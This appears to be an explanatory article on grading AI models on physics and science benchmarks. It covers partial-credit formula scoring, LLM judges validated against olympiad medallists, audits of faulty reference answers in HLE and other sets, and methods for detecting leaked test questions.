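- score = 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6
- score = 0 if r is larger

If the program runs into an error at any point, the score is also zero.

Suppose the reference is 2L sin ωt and the model answers 2L sin 2ωt. The reference tree has seven nodes: 2, L, the sine, ω, t and two multiplications. Inserting the extra 2 takes one edit, so r = 1/7 and the score is 60 − 14.3, or about 46.

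Physics formulas are often sums of terms with separate meanings, such as the contributions of an external field and of a charge. A model that omits one term has made one mistake, even if the term is long. Qiu and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty for adding or removing a whole branch of the tree, counting a branch of x nodes as min(x, 0.6(x − 5) + 5) edits. A missing branch of ten nodes counts as eight edits instead of ten, which raises the score from 27 to 33 when the reference tree has 30 nodes.

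The score doesn't depend on the working or on what the nodes mean. If L is a length, the answer 2 sin ωt can't be right because it isn't a length. But it is one edit away from the reference, so it also gets 46 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the original test, had an accuracy of 36.9 percent and an EED score of 49.5, compared with 61.9 percent and 70.4 for physics students at Peking University. Qiu and colleagues estimate that 500 problems graded with EED scores distinguish between models just as effectively as about 1,500 problems marked right or wrong.

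That estimate is probably too optimistic. It compares the uncertainty of a score with its size, and partial credit makes scores larger whether or not it adds information. The gap between two models, measured in standard errors, is a better test. By the researchers' own figures, o3 and o4-mini are about 1.8 standard errors apart on the EED score and 2.0 on plain accuracy. The EED score separates Gemini 2.5 Pro from o3 better than accuracy does (1.3 standard errors against 0.8).

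### Two ways to write the same tension

The PHYBench grader has also given zero to a correct answer. In one problem, three identical balls of weight P touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope.

The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the top ball presses on each lower ball with a force N at an angle to the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3). The vertical parts of the three forces carry the weight, so 3N√(2/3) = P and N = P/√6. The horizontal part, N/√3 = P/(3√2), pushes each lower ball outwards. The rope pulls each ball in two directions 60 degrees apart, which together give an inward force of √3 T. Setting this equal to P/(3√2) gives T = P/(3√6).

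In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, an audit of physics benchmarks, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a grader gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol zero for an answer equivalent to the reference. The model gave a tension of P/(3√6), and the reference is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of P/(3√6) by √6 gives √6P/18, so both are about 0.136P.

The method as described should have given 100 points, because it checks for equality before comparing trees. The program most likely failed to read or convert the formula, which automatically scores zero. *CMPhysBench* (2025) extends the method to equations, intervals, matrices and inequalities, but the extended version still depends on reading every formula correctly.

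### Rules first, then a model

A language model used as a judge can usually recognise that P/(3√6) and √6P/18 are equal, but running one on every answer is slow. Zheng and colleagues therefore combine rules with a model to grade answers to the PHYSICS dataset, which has 8,284 text problems, each in English and Chinese, from more than 100 textbooks. A rule-based program that can convert units checks the answer first. If it rejects the answer, a language model checks it again, and the answer counts as wrong only if both reject it.

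The researchers compared several graders on a test set of about 2,000 answers that people had checked.

| Grader | Correct verdicts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 38.6% | 1 min 46 s |
| Rules, then GPT-4o | 58.6% | 20 min 25 s |
| Rules, then xVerify, a small judge model for mathematics | 83.3% | 4 min 28 s |
| Rules, then xVerify with extra training on physics answers | 95.9% | 4 min 37 s |

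GPT-4o wrote the test answers as alternative forms of correct ones, which rules handle especially badly, so the first figure doesn't mean that rules misjudge most ordinary answers. The extra training data came from the same process, so the 95.9 percent is probably inflated.

Adding the second check still has a large effect on real scores. On the PHYSICS test set, o3 scored 23.3 percent with rules alone, behind DeepSeek-R1 at 27.6 percent. With the second check, o3 scored 58.9 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.3 percent, reversing their ranking.

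The second check runs only on answers that the rules rejected, so it can recover right answers but can't catch wrong ones that the rules accepted. A wrong answer is marked correct if either grader accepts it.

### Marks for each step

Grading the working requires a list of steps to look for. *PhysReason* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides one for each of 1,200 physics problems, 81 percent of which have diagrams. The reference solutions average 8.1 steps overall and 15.6 for the hardest quarter of the problems.

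In one problem, ball A swings down on a string and hits an identical ball B at speed v, and the two stick together. The solver has to find the height from which A started, the tension in the string just before the collision, and the energy lost. The height and the tension take one step each, while the energy lost takes two steps because the solver first needs the speed after the collision.

The answer score weights each part by its number of steps. A model that gets the height and tension right but the energy wrong scores 2/4, or 50 percent. For the process score, a language model finds the passage that matches each reference step and gives half a mark for the formula and half for the result. Suppose the model correctly writes mv = 2mv′ for the collision but solves for v′ incorrectly, then puts the wrong speed into a correct energy formula. It earns 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 marks out of 4, or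 75 percent.

Process scores were higher than answer scores for every model that Zhang and colleagues tested on the full benchmark. DeepSeek-R1, the best of them, had an answer score of 32.0 percent and a process score of 51.5 percent on the hardest problems.

Process scores tend to be higher than final-answer scores because the final answer depends on every step being right. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and each has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The average process score is then 95 percent, but the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. For 16 steps, it is 44 percent.

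Errors in the steps of a solution are not independent. DeepSeek-R1 had a process score of 51.5 percent on solutions of about 16 steps. If its errors were independent, it would have got almost no answers right, but it got 32.0 percent right. Some of its solutions must have been correct throughout, while others went wrong early and lost most of the later marks too.

Language models grade the steps of a solution much more accurately when their task is narrow. Zhang and colleagues checked 1,000 solutions by hand and asked language models to find the first wrong step in each. Models that received the whole solution and the reference together were right 33 to 38 percent of the time. When the models matched and graded the steps one by one, they were right 97 to 98 percent of the time. Their accuracy on final answers rose from 88–93 percent to about 99 percent.

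Matching against a reference solution can wrongly reject a valid method. A model that uses conservation of energy where the reference uses forces may have no step that matches. *PhysElite*, a set of 11,586 olympiad training problems, avoids this by splitting the model's own derivation into steps and grading each as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0). This can be too lenient, because routine steps raise the score and an otherwise correct derivation from a wrong starting point may still earn many marks.

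The choice of score also changed the ranking on PhysElite. Grok 4.2 had the highest answer score, 33.7 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest process score, 49.6 percent against 47.6 for Grok. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the three judges, along with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so its two-point lead is weak evidence that its working was better.

Step grading can also penalise short solutions. On OmniPhys, Chen and colleagues told the models to limit each step to 30 words and include only core deductions, then graded them on the share of reference steps they showed. A model that followed the instructions may have lost marks for steps it worked out but didn't write down. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem on HiPhO by counting the higher of the answer score and the step score.

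### Checking the judge against medallists

The most elaborate method is to have a language model mark solutions with an official rubric, which gives more points for some steps than for others. Zhao and colleagues tested this method for ScienceArena on five models' answers to the 2025 IPhO and IChO theory papers. Two olympiad gold medallists in each subject marked the answers together and agreed on the scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the same answers. On both papers, each Gemini model's total for every set of answers was within one point of the medallists' total, out of 30 points in physics and 60 in chemistry.

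Agreement on individual items was looser.

| Judge | Exam | Correlation with medallists | Average error, as a share of the item's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | IPhO 2025 | 0.83 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | IPhO 2025 | 0.83 | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | IChO 2025 | 0.91 | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | IChO 2025 | 0.87 | 13.8% |

In physics, the judges were off by about 0.07 points per item, which adds up to nearly three points over the paper's 40 items. But the totals differed by at most one point, so many errors must have cancelled out. The judges are therefore more reliable for a model's total than for individual subquestions.

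The medallists marked together, so the results don't show how much two of them would have differed if they had marked separately. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether the judges disagree with human markers more than human markers disagree with each other.

Zhao and colleagues reached this close agreement only after they built the experts' reasons for their marks into the system, required separate scores for the parts of each rubric, and added rules for known problem cases, such as chemistry answers that merely resemble the right one. The judge may give credit only for what a solution states explicitly. It also needs an accurate copy of the official solution and rubric.

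The researchers adjusted the system using the same two exams, so it may do somewhat worse on others. For the 2026 papers, they used a stricter version of the judge that also received images of the exam pages when available, so the comparison with medallists doesn't directly cover the 2026 results.

Judges can still score chemistry answers too high. Given 50 answers about molecular structure and stereochemistry, four judges scored 5, 8, 9 and 21 of them, respectively, at least half a point too high.

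### Gemini judges and Gemini answers

Gemini models took the top three places in ScienceArena, and the judges were also Gemini models. If a judge gives higher scores to answers written in the style of its own model family, that preference could have influenced the ranking.

Two results provide some evidence against a large bias. The judges' totals were within a point of the medallists' totals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for the four models from other companies. On the four 2026 papers, the Gemini judge ranked GPT-5.5 first, almost four points ahead of the best Gemini model.

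Zhao and colleagues also had six models mark the same answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash, three times each. The table shows the average totals.

| Judge | IPhO 2026, out of 30 | IChO 2026, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.75 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.75 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.25 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 27.75 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.1 | 54.8 |

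Gemini 3.5 Flash gave its own physics answers the highest total, about 1.4 points above the average of the other judges. But it also gave 29.75 points to four models from other companies on the physics paper, which suggests general leniency more than favouritism. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored the Gemini answers higher than either Gemini judge did. The two lowest chemistry totals came from Qwen and DeepSeek, which worked from text descriptions of the exam pages.

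The experiment can't rule out a small bias, because the judges marked only Gemini's answers. A fuller test would have the same judges also mark answers by GPT-5.5 and Claude, to see whether each judge gives higher marks to models from its own family. For now, a difference of one or two points between models on a 30-point paper is too small to rely on.

### Matching the method to the answer

The best method depends mainly on how many forms a correct answer can take.

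| Kind of answer | Suitable method | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, true or false | Exact match | Lucky guesses |
| Number with a unit | Unit conversion, then a tolerance chosen for the question | Wrong physics that gives nearly the right number |
| Formula | Computer algebra, then a language model for the answers it rejects | Wrong formulas that the model accepts |
| Molecule in SMILES | A program that rebuilds the molecule and compares it with the reference | A correct structure written in faulty code |
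| Derivation | A language model with an official rubric, checked against human markers | Too much credit for vague claims, too little for unusual methods |
| Drawing | A human marker | Cost, and differences between markers |

The EED score is most useful as a supplement for grading formulas, particularly with weaker models that get very few exactly right. Drawings still need human graders because language models can score them far too generously, as GPT-5.1 seems to have done on the OmniPhys drawing tasks.

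## How many wrong answers are the benchmark's fault?

Even a grader that compares answers perfectly will reject a correct one if the reference answer is wrong, and no grader can properly score a question that has no single answer. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues published an audit of six physics benchmarks, done mostly by physicists at Yale. They conclude that the benchmark or its grader was at fault in most of the rejections they examined.

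Three of the six draw on existing exercises and exams: UGPhysics (undergraduate level), PRISM-Physics (more advanced) and PHYBench (up to olympiad level). Experts wrote new questions for the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions; CMT-Benchmark, on the theory of materials such as magnets and superconductors; and CritPt, a set of research-level challenges.

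The audit covers only text questions with a definite final answer. It excludes 28 of the 230 HLE physics questions because they include images, and 549 of the 1,401 PRISM-Physics questions because they depend on images. Questions with images can have the same faults as text questions, as well as cropped figures and missing labels, so their error rates could be higher.

### Model, grader or benchmark

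The auditors gave each case one of three labels. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct reference. A grader error is a right answer that the grader rejected, as in the rope problem from PHYBench. In a PRISM-Physics problem about a diver, the model's answers scored zero even though they differed from the reference only in notation, such as x(t) instead of x.

A benchmark error is a fault in the question or the reference answer. One HLE question asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two angles. The reference answer is −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because 1 − cos θ never is. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered 2 − √2. A UGPhysics question asks whether a mass on a spring can ever return to its resting position sooner with less friction than the amount that just prevents overshooting. The reference answer is no, but it can, because with less friction the mass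 arrives faster and then overshoots. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed.

The auditors checked questions from their own subfields. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, one specialist handled each question and outlined an approach before looking at any reference solution. For the other four benchmarks, PhD students saw the question, the reference, the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review.

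That preliminary review is a weakness, since it could have led two reviewers to make the same mistake. Two students reviewed 196 cases and disagreed on 56, which a third review resolved. In 34 of the 56, they disagreed only about whether to blame the question or the grader. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model. Even if the model had been at fault in all 22, model errors would have accounted for at most 34 of the 250 cases audited on these four benchmarks, or 14 percent.

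### Which answers the auditors saw

On those four benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The model had up to five attempts per question on PHYBench and HLE, and one on UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics.

| Benchmark | Cases audited | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
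| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

On the three benchmarks drawn from existing material, 148 of the 152 cases (97 percent) were benchmark or grader errors. This does not show that 97 percent of the model's wrong answers were right, because a flawed question may have no right answer, and the auditors never saw questions that the model failed four times and then solved.

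The scores before and after the audit give a better estimate of the model's share of the wrong answers. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol got 52.7 percent of 202 HLE physics questions wrong, or about 107. After the audit, it got 21.3 percent of the remaining 116 wrong, or about 25. So roughly a quarter of its original failures were on questions the auditors kept, compared with 8 percent of the audited cases (8 of 98). The estimate is rough because the answers came from separate runs.

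The auditors also did not check the answers that the graders accepted on these four benchmarks, so any wrong answers among them still count as correct.

### Better grading or fewer questions?

Scores rose on all six benchmarks. The last two columns show the average number of questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got right in one pass through the set, calculated from its scores.

| Benchmark | Questions, before and after | Score before | Score after | Right before | Right after |
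|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 26.5 | 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 13.0 | 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| HLE physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 95.5 | 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30.5 | 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 22.6 | 47.3 |

On PHYBench, the rise comes almost entirely from regrading. Dropping the 13 faulty questions could have raised the score only to about 30 percent. Regrading with a language model that recognised equivalent formulas added the other 60 points. Under the original grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 20 points ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol, but after regrading they were within half a point of each other.

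On HLE physics, the number of right answers fell slightly, so the score rose only because the question set shrank. Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions instead of repairing them, so the model's performance on corrected versions is unknown. Its score on the full set would have been about 45 percent if it had solved none of them and about 88 percent if it had solved them all. The researchers report that the model often correctly solved questions whose reference answers were wrong, which makes the lower figure unlikely, but they don't say how often.

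Faulty questions also hide differences between models, because every model fails them. On HLE physics, the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, rose from 24.3 to 38.8 percent. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose more, so the gap between them grew from 23 to 40 points.

The CMT-Benchmark result is more convincing. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and removed only one. The judge was the same before and after, so the 12 additional right answers come mainly from the repairs. Some repairs corrected the reference answer, while others added a missing assumption to the question.

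One CritPt question needed repair because it left out an assumption. It asked for the energy of a lattice of spins without saying whether each spin operator includes a factor of one half. Both conventions are common, and they give energies that differ by a factor of four.

Repairs explain little of the large rise on CritPt, though. The original 32.3 percent comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and covers 70 challenges, of which the auditors reviewed 56. Even if the model had failed all the other 14, it would have scored about 40 percent on those 56. In the audit's evaluation, the model scored 82.6 percent on the same 56 before any repairs.

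The remaining gap of at least 42 points must come from differences in the evaluation. CritPt's official answers are secret, so the auditors derived their own. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the original grader rejects many correct answers, as happened on PHYBench. The new reference answers may also share some of the model's mistakes, because the auditors could use AI tools to derive them. The audit also gave GPT-5.6-Sol tools, which may not match the original test conditions.

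Anthropic's separate correction of CritPt supports the higher score. Its experts revised 31 problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4 percent. However, Anthropic was testing its own model and used a different judge.

### What the model still got wrong

Of the 462 questions that remained after the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol still failed 45 in at least three of four attempts. Nineteen of these were from HLE physics.

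Some answers were correct results for a slightly different question. One HLE question asks for the sum of three symmetry factors, which are numbers used in particle physics calculations. The model found the right factors (48, 16 and 128) in all four attempts, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. In a PHYBench problem about interference, it used a wavelength that the question had explicitly excluded.

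In other cases it applied a familiar result where its conditions didn't hold. One HLE question concerns a projectile that explodes in flight. The centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path as long as they are all in the air. If they land at different times, this result can't be used to work out where they land, because their landing points don't describe the system at any one moment. None of its four attempts accounted for this.

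The model also overlooked special cases. It accepted a claim that a certain material is superconducting, although the question allowed for the possibility that electrons can't move between sites, which would rule out superconductivity. These are real reasoning errors, but much narrower than the original scores suggested.

### Chemistry and biology in Humanity's Last Exam

Before the physics audit, the research organisation FutureHouse checked HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and concluded that about 29 percent had answers that conflict with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

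One of its examples asks which noble gas made up the smallest share of all matter on Earth in 2002. The reference answer is oganesson, but physicists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element. Calculations suggest that it would be a solid, and it may be too reactive to count as noble.

The way the exam's makers collected questions made such errors likely. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal article on HLE by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers, reports that the submission system rejected questions that leading models could answer. Like the way questions were selected for MME-SCI, this tends to let in questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

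*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, with about 13,000 questions passing and going on to expert review. If only 3 percent of those attempts had a wrong reference answer and all of them got through, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16 percent. The reviewers could have removed them, but they did not have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes.

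The makers replied with their own figures. They had students from leading US universities solve two samples of 200 questions, and used the first round to find and fix common faults. In the second round, experts still disagreed with 15.4 percent of the reference answers. A separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18 percent, or 25 percent if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as faulty. Much of the difference from FutureHouse's 29 percent may therefore come from how many experts must object.

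The article argues that a single reviewer may not know the decades-old paper that settles a question, and that some answers come from unpublished laboratory experience. It also says that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while critics looked for proof that the answer was true. These points explain some of the disputes, but the last is weaker because the exam's rules required unambiguous questions.

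The makers' estimate is much lower than the Yale figure for physics, where the auditors found faults in at least 86 of 202 questions (43 percent). Physics may have a higher share of faulty questions than the rest of the exam. The Yale auditors also counted missing assumptions as faults and did not give question writers a chance to reply. If 15.4 percent of the 202 questions were faulty and GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all of those, removing them would raise its score from 47 to about 56 percent, not 79. Faulty questions clearly lower HLE scores, but the size of the effect is still disputed.

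### Why are PhysElite scores so low?

The results of *PhysElite*, published in August 2026, are harder to explain. The best model tested, xAI's Grok 4.2, solved 33.7 percent of the 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems, while prize-winning students scored 48.5 percent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.8 percent, yet it won gold on all 13 HiPhO exams, with 84 percent of the points on the 2025 IPhO theory paper.

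| | Answer score | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 33.7% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 49.6% |
| o3-mini, without diagrams | 26.2% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.8% | 41.4% |
| Students, best attempt per problem | 48.5% | 65.2% |

The problems come from the training materials of 15 first-prize winners at Chinese secondary schools, including textbooks, handouts, private exams and past competition papers. The researchers scanned about 15,000 problems, converted them to text with recognition software, then corrected the text by hand and removed duplicates. Mechanics makes up 58 percent of the collection, and two thirds of the answers are formulas.

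Each model attempted every problem in Chinese and in English, without tools. The three judge models allowed a numerical error of up to 5 percent. A problem with several parts counted as solved only if every part was correct.

The overall scores don't quite match the scores by subject. Grok's five subject scores average 31.6 percent when weighted by the number of problems, but its overall score is 33.7 percent. Other models have similar gaps. These gaps don't affect the comparison with official exams, where the difference is far larger.

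All-or-nothing marking could explain a large part of the gap, but probably not all of it. A model that would earn 70 percent of an olympiad marker's points on three-part problems may solve only about a third of them completely. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.7 percent on OlympiadBench, which also grades only final answers, and only 41.4 percent on PhysElite even with credit for correct steps.

The researchers checked 800 randomly chosen problems against the original scans and found no errors in the text, translation or solution steps. They did not have experts solve the problems independently, which is how the Yale specialists established answers for CritPt.

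Several of the sample problems printed in the paper have faults of the kind the Yale auditors found:

- One is a laboratory task in which the solver has to make a spectrum with a piece of a CD-ROM, take measurements and find the temperature of a lamp's filament. The printed text gives no measurements, so a model could only guess the expected 2,940 kelvin.
- Another asks for an estimate with an accuracy of about 20 percent, and its solution accepts anything from 10 to 17 centimetres. The judges' instructions allow only 5 percent around 13 centimetres, so they could reject an answer of 12.
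- In a third, three masses slide inwards from distance 2r to r along spiral tracks, pulled by each other's gravity. The printed solution gives a time of (π/2)√(r³/GM′), where M′ is the effective mass pulling each one inwards. But a mass falling straight towards the centre would take (π/2 + 1)√(r³/GM′), and a longer track can't be faster.

The last error may come from shortening the solution for the paper. Even so, three doubtful problems among a handful of examples are hard to reconcile with a check that found no errors in 800.

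The student scores limit how many of a model's wrong answers could be due to wrong reference answers. Students matched the reference answer on 48.5 percent of the problems, so, coincidences aside, at most 51.5 percent of the reference answers can be wrong. Removing that share of the problems would raise Gemini 3 Pro's score from 21.8 percent to at most 45 percent (21.8/48.5), still far below its results on official papers. This limit doesn't cover ambiguous questions, where students who have trained on similar material may guess the intended meaning more easily than a model.

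**Model settings.** The ranking of the models is suspicious. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, can't take images, so it worked without the diagrams. It still outscored GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are much newer and did see them. Claude Opus 4.6 also outscored both, although it ran without extended reasoning and they supposedly ran with it. The simplest explanation is that some of the newer models were allowed too little reasoning. Readers can't check this, because the paper refers them to an appendix for the settings, but that appendix contains only the prompts and general conditions.

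Another experiment suggests that the models could have scored higher if they had been allowed to run code. On 400 of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 15 points when it could run short Python programs. The programs added no knowledge of physics, so the model must have understood how to solve many problems but made mistakes in the calculation. The researchers deliberately chose more problems with numerical answers and equations for this experiment, so the gain would probably be smaller on the whole collection.

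**Unfamiliar problems.** The researchers suggest that models have trained on official competition problems but not on daily practice material. Their main evidence is that most models did worst on medium-difficulty problems. Four models scored more than ten points higher on the hard problems than on the medium ones, while students did worse as difficulty rose. This fits the explanation, but medium problems might also have more parts or more unstated assumptions, and the paper doesn't test for either. The collection also includes past competition papers, so it isn't entirely new.

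Some wrong answers are clearly the models' fault. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the thickness of a transparent film from a graph of the light passing through it. It derived the right formula, which uses the spacing between the graph's peaks, but read the spacing as 10 terahertz instead of about 2.35. This gave a thickness of 11.5 micrometres instead of 50. Optics was the students' best subject, at 57.3 percent, but one of the leading models' weakest. Harsh marking or wrong reference answers would probably hurt both groups in the same subjects, so the models probably do have a real weakness in optics.

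The students' lead over the models is less certain than it looks, because two or three students attempted each problem and the human baseline counts only the best result. If their successes were independent, a score of 48.5 percent would mean that a single student solved between 20 and 28 percent of the problems. The students probably solved many of the same problems, so a single student's score is likely higher. The best model may have done about as well as one prize-winning student.

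### Diagrams from the solutions

PhysElite also includes process diagrams, which show a later stage of the solution, such as the path of a particle. In the main test, models saw only the question's own diagrams. The researchers then also gave six models either the process diagram or a written hint about the solution.

| Model | Gain in answer score, process diagram | Gain in answer score, written hint |
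|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +2.7 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +2.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | +2.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The researchers conclude that diagrams guide models much better than equivalent text. But they don't show that the text hints contained the same information as the diagrams, so weak hints may explain the difference.

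More surprisingly, neither kind of help made much difference. The researchers judged that about two thirds of the errors in a sample of Claude's wrong answers came early in the solution, for example when Claude misunderstood the situation or chose the wrong law. A drawing of the solution should help with those errors, yet Claude gained only 0.3 points. Perhaps Claude could not use the drawings, or perhaps many answers failed for reasons that no hint could fix, such as a single wrong part or a disputed reference answer.

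### What an audit of a sample would settle

The score of 33.7 percent is weak evidence that current models can't solve most olympiad problems. The marking rule and the undisclosed settings probably account for much of the gap, and the printed samples suggest that faulty problems add to it. None of the published results show how large each effect is.

An audit of about 300 randomly chosen problems could measure how many are faulty. Two olympiad medallists would solve each problem before seeing the reference answer, and note whether it has a single answer. If they found 20 percent faulty, the true rate would probably be between 15 and 25 percent. The sample should include problems the models solved, so that the medallists can also catch wrong answers that the judges accepted.

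The same models would then attempt the valid problems again, with long reasoning and published settings, and people would mark each part separately. If Gemini 3 Pro's score rose to around 80 percent, it would no longer conflict with the model's olympiad results. If it stayed below 50 percent, the results on the official exams would need explaining, and the most likely explanation would be that models have seen too many similar problems.

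## How much do leaked questions, answer format and language change a score?

Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell which exam questions a model was trained on. But they can search the training sets that are public. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) did this for physics, and also measured how one model's score varied with the format and language of the questions. Leaked questions, format and language can each change a score even if the model is no better at physics.

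### Searching for leaked questions

Yang compared three public training sets with six physics tests, including PhyX, PhysReason and the physics part of OlympiadBench. Researchers usually look for leaked questions by counting shared five-word sequences.

A test question might read, "A ball falls from rest from a height of 20 metres. How long does it take to land?" Its 18 words contain 14 five-word sequences. If a training set has the same question with "stone" instead of "ball", the two versions share 12 sequences. The overlap is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences across both texts, here 12/16 = 0.75. Yang's search flags any pair with an overlap of at least 0.4.

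Suppose the training set has this version instead: "Someone drops a stone from a 20-metre tower. After how many seconds does it hit the ground?" The answer is still about two seconds, but the two questions have no five-word sequence in common, so the search misses the pair.

To catch such paraphrases, Yang used an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Yang measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and flagged pairs at 0.85 or above. One real paraphrase in an undergraduate physics collection had a word overlap of only 0.31 but a cosine of 0.91.

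Two different problems about falling stones can also have a high cosine similarity. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, therefore classified each flagged pair as either the same problem with new wording or numbers, or a different problem on the same topic.

Yang searched 42,352 physics and chemistry records from the SciInstruct training set. The word search found nothing. The embedding search found 4,846 candidate pairs, and the language model classified 134 of them as near-duplicates.

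| Cosine similarity | Candidate pairs | Near-duplicates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 17 | 17 | 100% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 127 | 10 | 7.9% |
| 0.87 to 0.90 | 1,159 | 54 | 4.7% |
| 0.85 to 0.87 | 3,543 | 53 | 1.5% |

Few of the candidates below 0.90 are near-duplicates, but this group is so large that it contains 107 of the 134 found. More near-duplicates probably lie just below the cut-off of 0.85. Yang found none in the other two training sets, but searched only 200 records of one of them.

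The search may also miss questions that leaked in another language, and Yang plans a version that looks for them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts translations, paraphrases and discussions of test questions as contamination.

### From exposure to a higher score

If SciInstruct contains a near-duplicate of a benchmark question, any model trained on that record has been exposed to the question. The duplicate alone doesn't establish that a particular model was trained on SciInstruct, memorized the question, or would otherwise have got it wrong.

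The number of leaked questions limits how much they could directly affect a score. Of the 134 pairs, 46 involve the 1,000 PhyX questions in the audit. If each of those pairs turned a wrong answer into a right one, the PhyX score would rise by 4.6 points. The limit is almost 12 points for the physics part of MMMU-Pro, which has seven pairs but only 60 questions.

These limits assume that a leaked question helps a model only with that question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested this assumption with programming and logic problems. They mainly used Olmo 3, a small model whose training data is public. They trained it on duplicates of half the questions in a test, then tested it on both halves.

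Training a model on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, raised its accuracy by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, exact duplicates added 11.5 points on the half used in training and 6.5 on the other half. Scores on related tests mostly didn't change. Training on texts similar to the MuSR questions but not duplicates of them barely helped, so familiarity with the topic doesn't explain the gains.

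Even a small share of duplicates can have this effect. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about four in every 10,000 items in the real training data were reworded duplicates. At that rate, accuracy on MuSR questions with no duplicate in the training data still rose by 10 to 11 points. Standard filters would have done little to prevent this, since none that the researchers tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the reworded duplicates they had found.

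One way to check for contamination is to compare a model's accuracy on leaked and unleaked questions from the same test. On MuSR, that comparison would have shown no difference despite a gain of 20 points. The experiments included no physics questions or pictures, so it is unclear whether the same would be true of physics questions with diagrams.

Yang's own training experiment may be an example of the same effect. Yang trained a small version of Qwen3-VL on 2,268 problems, after removing near-duplicates of the test questions. Its average score on PhysOlym-A, a new set of 500 olympiad problems, rose from 8.0 to 26.3 percent, while its score on the older OlympiadBench rose by only 6.9 points. Yang interprets the smaller gain as a sign of contamination, which would have left less room for improvement. But the training problems came partly from the same olympiad archives and handouts as PhysOlym-A,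 so the model may have become better at that kind of problem.

### Exams that are newer than the model

A more direct solution is to test models on questions that didn't exist when they were trained. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) do this with mathematics competitions. After each competition, they copy and check the problems and run the leading models, usually within hours or a few days. Each model attempts every problem four times, and its score is the average. The leaderboard marks any model released after the competition.

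A model released before an exam can't have trained on its questions, unless someone leaked them early or the company updated the model in the few days between the exam and the model's evaluation. If the model came out after the exam, the questions, solutions and forum discussions may have been online while the company was training it. Its score may still be due to reasoning alone, but the release date is no longer evidence for that.

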